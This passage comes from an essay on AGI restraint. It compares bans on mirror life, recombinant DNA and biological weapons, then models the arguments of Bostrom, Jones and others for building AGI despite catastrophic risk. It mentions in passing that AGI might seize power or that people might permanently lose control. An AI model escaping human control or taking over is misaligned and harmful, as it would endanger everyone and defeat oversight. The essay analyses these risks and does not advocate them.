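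So far these measures have required almost no sacrifice because, according to Adamala and her co-authors, no one appears to be trying to build a mirror bacterium. No determined laboratory or government with a secret programme has yet tested them.

### The dissent

Hardly anyone argues for creating mirror bacteria. People disagree about how likely the danger is and how much other research to restrict because of it.

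Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, is the most prominent critic. Zhu (2025) agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms, but says that mirror life is far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make the longest mirror protein fragment yet reported. He thinks restricting basic research now would be like banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. The immune system might also respond to mirror bacteria better than Adamala and colleagues expect, since some of the sugars on cell surfaces are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, told Ornes that harm from mirror organisms was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

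Zhu would rather tighten the rules in stages. He says that when somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from separate parts, there will still be time to legislate before anyone can make a mirror version. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for RAND by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), rejects this approach because there are few reliable early warnings and it might be too late to contain mirror life once someone first creates it. The ordinary cell may also be closer than Zhu expected. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations, although it wasn't alive in the usual sense.

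People who accept the danger still disagree about where research should stop. Adamala would stop short of mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins, because she thinks they would bring mirror life too close. Zhu wants to develop them because they might speed up the search for new drugs. John Evans and four colleagues look for a compromise in which exploratory research would be reviewed at decision points before it went further. Their article is described in Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (2025). The biologists at least agree on what mirror life is, whereas AI researchers would have to set a similar limit without agreeing on what counts as AGI.

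### Three earlier cases

Scientists and governments have tried restraint before, with mixed results. The table includes mirror life for comparison.

| Case | Who acted | On what evidence | Intended duration | How others could check | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading researchers | Plausible hazards that had harmed nobody | Until researchers agreed on safeguards | Scientists knew one another's work | Apparently, for less than a year |
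| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Governments | Decades of weapons research | Permanent | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it for about 20 years |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Scientists, ethicists and lawmakers | Known technical errors and moral objections | Disputed | Ethics committees, trial registers and journalists | Mostly, with one known breach |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Scientists, then funders | Biological reasoning and indirect experiments | Until evidence shows it isn't dangerous | Mainly grant applications | So far, with nobody known to be trying |

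In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have put together from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to risks. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

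The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that Asilomar was "incredibly messy and human", and that the participants didn't start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability. Yet people often cite it as a model of scientists governing themselves. A larger problem with using it as a precedent for AGI is that researchers found safeguards they considered good enough. One was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, the kind of protection that Adamala and colleagues reject for mirror life. The 1974 moratorium shows that scientists can pause promising work for some months when they expect to resume it, but it is little evidence of whether they would give the work up.

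The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was meant to be permanent. Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States could rely on its nuclear deterrent. Joy called this decision a shining example of relinquishment. The convention prohibits developing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows research on the same microbes for peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

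The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

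The Soviet government hid a project of that size despite having promised not to have one, which is evidence against relying on an AGI treaty without inspectors. It cheated partly because it suspected the Americans of cheating too, and partly because it thought it could control the weapons. A proof that nobody can control AGI would weaken the second motive, but only in a government that believed the proof. Kalra and colleagues worry that some government might likewise mistake mirror life for a controllable weapon. They want the United States to promise never to develop it, even if it suspects that other countries are doing so. States in an arms race usually do the opposite, and such a promise makes sense only for a weapon that would endanger its owner as much as the enemy.

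Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium on it, as NDTV reported. One reason was that the procedure wasn't yet safe or reliable, which would justify a ban only until the technique improved. The other was that changing people's descendants would "jeopardize the inherent and therefore equal dignity of all human beings" (quoted in UN News, 2015), an objection that would remain however good the technique became. People who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban can support the same moratorium, so their disagreement can stay hidden for years.

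In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A journalist had found his plans in a register of clinical trials, but only after the pregnancy had begun, and several foreign scientists who knew of the project hadn't alerted the authorities. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime. A third edited child was born in 2019. One breach didn't end the restraint, because the three children are not a danger to anyone else. The same record would be a failure for AGI or mirror bacteria if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

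### Technologies that people gave up

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected further examples to test the common belief that people always build whatever is profitable. Its founder, Katja Grace, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that holding back valuable technologies is common. She noted that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for about three decades, although the bacterium kills around 500,000 people a year. She also listed human genetic modification, which could make a country more competitive but hardly any country pursues, even without a treaty. Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger later studied nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines in more detail.

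These examples refute the claim that restraint never happens. Sceptics reply that most of the technologies on such lists were slowed in some places, not stopped everywhere. Orders for new reactors largely stopped in the United States after 1978, but France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Slowing AGI development is useful if AGI can eventually be made safe, but much less useful if it never can be. Some of the technologies may also have been easier to give up because they had little value. Grace herself conceded that biological and chemical weapons might not be very useful.

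The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that when states or companies compete hard enough, those that adopt a powerful technology tend to displace those that don't, whatever either of them would prefer. A country that forgoes a streptococcus vaccine loses lives, but no rival conquers it as a result. Many governments and companies believe that falling behind in AI would be far worse for them. However, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas noted in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that historians easily overlook successful restraint, because a weapon or machine that nobody built leaves few traces. Restraint has therefore probably succeeded more often than the familiar cases suggest, though perhaps never with a technology that people wanted as much as they want AGI.

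### How AGI differs

AGI is harder to give up than mirror bacteria because people expect far more from it. The two-state race model gives a rough idea of the difference. With AGI worth 10 to the winner and a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100, building alone had a positive expected value only if the risk was below about 9%. If a mirror bacterium were worth only 0.01 on the same scale, the threshold would be about one in 10,000. Biologists could therefore reject mirror life without being sure that the argument against it was right, since even a small chance was enough. Anyone trying to stop AGI needs much stronger evidence, or has to persuade people that its benefits are smaller than they think.

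A ban on AGI would also come much later in the technology's development than the warning about mirror life, which came at least ten years before anyone could make it. The researchers who gave up mirror life could move to neighbouring work, whereas AI companies have already spent many billions of dollars, and their employees and investors would lose a great deal if they stopped. Their products may also make other bans harder to keep. In a January 2026 essay cited by the Straits Times article, Amodei argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

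There is also no agreed account of how AGI would cause a catastrophe. For mirror bacteria, Adamala and colleagues described a specific chain of events, from weak immune recognition to uncontrolled spread, and specialists could challenge each step. Critics who doubt that chain mostly know which experiments would settle the matter. Some people who fear AGI expect it to seize power, while Landry and Ellen expect machinery to change the planet gradually without any plan. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. An impossibility proof could supply an account if it showed how the harm happens, but most existing results are about prediction and don't describe any harm.

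Governments have occasionally closed down a profitable industry. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists largely agreed on the chemistry, and monitoring stations could detect cheating. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, the stations picked up the increase and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. The manufacturers could also sell substitutes that did the same job. Aguirre's AI tools would have to be the substitutes for AGI, but AI companies expect to earn much more by replacing workers than by selling tools to them.

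## Arguments for building AGI anyway

The world would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, but Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a ban on AGI could deny everyone now alive a much longer life. In his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, he accepted a delay of ten million years in return for a small cut in existential risk. In the new paper, he counts only people who already exist, and so finds that even a high risk of extinction is often worth taking within a few years.

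### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only people alive today, rather than an impersonal one that includes everyone who might ever live. From this perspective, a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. Yampolskiy and Tamlyn Hunt have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a healthy person would be mad to play. Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery for a patient who might die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation.

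His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in any year, and somebody who kept that rate for life could expect about 1,400 more years. Suppose that a launch kills everyone with probability $x$, and otherwise a superintelligence cures ageing and gives everyone that low rate. The launch then raises life expectancy if

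$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. In Bostrom's model, $p_0$ is the risk of launching today, $r$ is the rate at which research reduces it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait is

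$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or no time at all if this is negative. Roughly 2.5% of people die during each year of delay, so another year is worthwhile only if research takes about two percentage points or more off the risk, or somewhat less when the risk is very high. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| How much research cuts the risk each year | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
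|---|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| By a tenth | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| By a hundredth | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| Not at all | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| Not at all, with future years discounted at 3% | Launch now | Never | Never | Never |

If somebody proved that research can't reduce the risk, one of the last two rows would apply. The discount rate then matters a lot. At 3% a year, most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they count for little, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

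Bostrom adds several refinements, including risk aversion and safety tests, which change the waiting times but not the general pattern. The most important refinement is that researchers may learn fastest once they have a real AGI to study. In his scenarios, they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year. He therefore suggests developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

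The advice to pause and study a finished AGI depends on safety being achievable. If the risk couldn't be reduced any further, studying the AGI wouldn't help, and people would learn this only after building an extremely dangerous machine. Pausing also requires them to contain the AGI while they study it.

Bostrom says that his calculations don't imply any particular policy, since nobody can simply choose a launch date. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security might move AI work into the military. A temporary halt might also become a permanent ban, though someone who accepted an impossibility proof might welcome that.

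### Who and what the calculation leaves out

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that people who care about their children have a reason to wait, but those who care about their elderly parents have a reason to hurry. He also said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that governments come closer to following it than to weighing all future generations equally. Another reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive is happy until the end.

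Even a little concern for future generations can greatly change calculations of how long to wait before launching AGI. One reader redid the calculations assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, this assumption extends the wait from eight months to about eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

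But if the risk can't fall, a willingness to sacrifice 10% of life expectancy for future generations lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97.1% to 96.8%. This is because the only alternative to launching is never to launch, which means giving up nearly all the extra years. People would therefore have to care about future generations far more to support a permanent ban on these grounds than to support a pause.

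Another critic pointed out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. If just two generations had accepted a 97% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving both would have been less than one in a thousand.

Several readers thought that Bostrom neglected other ways to live longer, such as ageing research or cronics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but said that ageing research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. The objection is stronger against building an AGI that can never be safe, because a permanent ban would leave centuries for ordinary medicine to improve. If people could expect to live 700 years without AGI, they should accept a risk of at most 50% to double that. But most people alive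 today would probably die before medicine got that far, so a strictly person-affecting calculation would hardly change.

Some readers also worried about fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom's model treats death as the worst outcome. If a failed launch were just bad enough to cancel out 1,400 years of good life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 49%.

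### Growth against extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied a similar gamble that involves income as well as lifespan. He thinks AI could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. In his basic model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction.

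Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, and that each 10% rise in consumption improves their lives by the same amount, however rich they already are (log utility). At first, running the AI for another year gains 0.10 of a year's consumption and loses 0.06, which is 1% of six. As people get richer, the value of life rises relative to consumption, and the loss equals the gain when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. This takes 40 years, by which time the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%.

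The result depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If the benefit of a further 10% rise in consumption halves each time consumption doubles, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of only about 4%.

The planner accepts much more risk if AI also lengthens people's lives, since rich people may gain little from buying more but still value extra years of life. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted the future at 1% a year, they should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%, even if the AI didn't make them any richer.

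Jones's basic model applies fairly directly to an AGI that can never be safe, because it assumes a constant yearly risk, which is one form of irreducible risk. But the model also assumes that people can switch the AI off once they are rich enough. If the proof showed that people would permanently lose control, they could not stop after 40 years, and the accumulated risk would keep rising.

The possibility of safety progress also changes the model. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses, and later corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

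Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers humanity as a whole, which doesn't age, so the risk of waiting is that some other catastrophe happens first. In his model, humanity should wait as long as each year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger fraction than the yearly risk of other catastrophes. On Ord's estimates, that risk is only about 0.07% a year, so even very slow progress would justify a long delay. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and he worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

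### Now or never

A simplified model can show what impossibility does to the choice. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let $B$ be the value of ordinary life without AGI and $G$ the gain over ordinary life if AGI goes well. If it goes badly, with probability $p$, people lose $B$. With a discount rate of 2% a year, the advantage of building AGI after $t$ years, compared with never building it, is

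$$e^{-0.02t}\,\big[(1-p)\,G-p\,B\big]$$

Suppose $G$ is four times $B$ and the risk today is 50%. Building now is better than never building by $1.5B$. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best wait is about 13 years, by which time the risk is 13% and the advantage has grown to about $2.6B$. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 2%, but the extra delay would lose more value than the extra safety would add.

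If research can't lower the risk, the expression in square brackets never changes, and waiting only shrinks it. After 13 years, the original $1.5B$ would be worth less than $1.2B$. So if the bracket is positive, people should build at once, and if it is negative, they should never build. It is positive when

$$p<\frac{G}{G+B}$$

which in this example means a risk below 80%. The limit varies a great deal with what people think AGI would add:

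| Gain from AGI, compared with ordinary life | Build now if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| One ninth as large | 10% |
| Equally large | 50% |
| Four times as large | 80% |
| 34 times as large (Bostrom's 1,400 years instead of 40) | 97% |

People who care about humanity's survival for its own sake will put a high value on $B$ and so have a low limit. Irreducible risk therefore doesn't justify a ban by itself. Two governments could accept the same proof that the risk is 20%, and one could ban AGI while the other built it immediately, without either making a reasoning error.

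A proof could even bring the launch forward. If research could reduce the risk from 50% to 20% but no further, the best wait would be just under nine years instead of 13, because waiting longer would not reduce the risk any more.

Someone who cares only about people now alive might support building AGI even given a proof that it would eventually end in catastrophe. Suppose superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old but had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Human extinction would be certain in the long run, yet the average person would live for another 93 years instead of 40. On Bostrom's figures, building would raise life expectancy as long as the yearly risk stayed below about 2.4%. Anyone who thinks this is a very bad trade must object to the loss of later generations or to how people would die.

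### Whether somebody will build it regardless

Some people who have weighed up AGI and decided against it may still want to build it because they expect somebody else will if they don't. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, attributes much of the pressure to build AGI to competition, the money at stake, military rivalry and the belief that technological progress is inevitable. He wants "Let's not build AGI right now, or maybe ever" to become an option that people can discuss.

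Sharpe's main evidence is that people have held back before. Besides biological weapons and recombinant DNA, he cites the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the 1967 treaty against nuclear weapons in orbit and the widespread bans on human cloning. He admits that the comparisons are imperfect. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and kept building bombs, atmospheric tests had no commercial value, and several of the agreements date from a period that may have been unusually favourable.

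People who want to stop AGI are often called Luddites. Sharpe answers with Katja Grace's remark that an AGI highly likely to destroy the world would be "the pinnacle of shittiness" as a technology. Rejecting a product because it doesn't work isn't hostile to technology.

Even if somebody is certain to build AGI, a careful developer should build it first only if doing so improves the outcome. Suppose that if the developer stays out, there is an 80% chance that a careless rival will build AGI, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does. The total risk of staying out is then 32%. If the careful developer could build AGI first at a 10% risk, and this kept the rival from building its own, joining would be the better choice. But if a proof showed that nobody could get the risk below 35%, joining would make matters worse. The argument that careful people should lead therefore applies to the "not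 yet safe" case. It weakens as the minimum risk rises, and it fails completely if AGI is certain to cause a catastrophe, because care then makes no difference to the outcome.

Inevitability also matters less than it seems to in the now-or-never calculation. If the risk can't fall and somebody will build AGI eventually, the only choice is when. People who think AGI is worth the risk will want it now, whether or not it is inevitable, while those who don't will want it as late as possible, since a catastrophe in 50 years is better than one tomorrow.

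### AI successors

Some people think it might be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our children. On this view, AI would succeed us as each generation succeeds the last, and parents don't usually consider it a disaster that their children will outlive them and run the world differently. If what matters is that someone is happy, learns and creates beautiful things, it seems arbitrary to insist that they be biological. AI successors might also be happier than people and far better at surviving in space.

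This argument changes the now-or-never calculation more than any of the others. If humanity's replacement would have some value $S$ of its own, the limit on acceptable risk becomes

$$p<\frac{G}{G+B-S}$$

If $G$ were still four times $B$ and successors were worth half as much as ordinary human life, the limit would rise from 80% to 89%. If successors were worth at least as much as humanity, no risk of replacement would be too high.

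But the argument is weakest if AGI can't be made safe. Parents influence how their children turn out, but people who couldn't control AGI also couldn't choose what kind of successors they got. These might be happy, miserable, or not conscious at all. Landry and Ellen's self-sustaining machinery, for example, could cover the planet without being conscious. The value of $S$ might then be zero or negative, and a negative value lowers the limit. If the successors' misery outweighed the value of ordinary human life by a factor of four, the limit would be 44%.

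Parents who make way for their children also aren't normally killed by them. Someone can think a world of happy machines would be wonderful and still object to murdering eight billion people to create it. Human extinction would be unnecessary if machines and people could share the future, and if they couldn't, that would be a reason to doubt how good the successors were.

The case for successors is also hard to combine with Bostrom's argument. His calculation includes only people who already exist, so if they all die, nothing that comes afterwards counts as a benefit. In the case for successors, existing people have relatively little weight. A supporter of AGI can make either argument, but would need a more complicated view of ethics to make both.

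### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Surgeons ask for a patient's consent before operating, and a superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone's consent would go too far because it would amount to a ban. He asks instead for informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000.

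In reply to a similar criticism online, Bostrom said that people can analyse a patient's options without taking the decision away from the patient. That's a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to act on the paper.

People impose some risks on each other without asking. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians, but few people think each pedestrian should have a veto. This seems fair because the risk is tiny, most people benefit from road transport, and an injured pedestrian can claim compensation. An AGI with an irreducible 10% risk of catastrophe clearly fails the first condition. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. AGI might not benefit everyone either, and some readers of Bostrom's paper doubted that the owners of a superintelligence would share life-extending technology with everybody else.

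Averages can hide unfairness. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A critic pointed out that, on this reading, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years each would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Exposing everyone to the same risk is fairer than sacrificing known victims, but it still needs a justification that people could accept before they knew the outcome.

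Supporters of AGI can answer that not everyone consents to a ban either. A ban would prevent a dying woman from taking a risk that might save her, and people like her make up a large part of the 170,000 who die each day. This is a serious harm, and opponents of AGI tend to pass over it too quickly. But while patients may generally choose dangerous surgery or drugs for themselves, her claim to AGI is weaker because it would also risk the lives of people who aren't ill.

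A majority vote wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because people have such different amounts to lose. At Bostrom's discount rate of 3%, and assuming that life after AGI is longer but no better, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of death of up to about 76%, while someone with 70 years left should accept only about 31%. If the risk were 50%, an older majority could impose it on young people who should reject it. Children and people not yet born couldn't vote at all.

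An impossibility proof would make voters' consent better informed in one way, because they would know that waiting wouldn't get them a safer version of AGI. They would still need to know how large the risk was, and they couldn't learn that from a proof that only ruled out a guarantee of safety.
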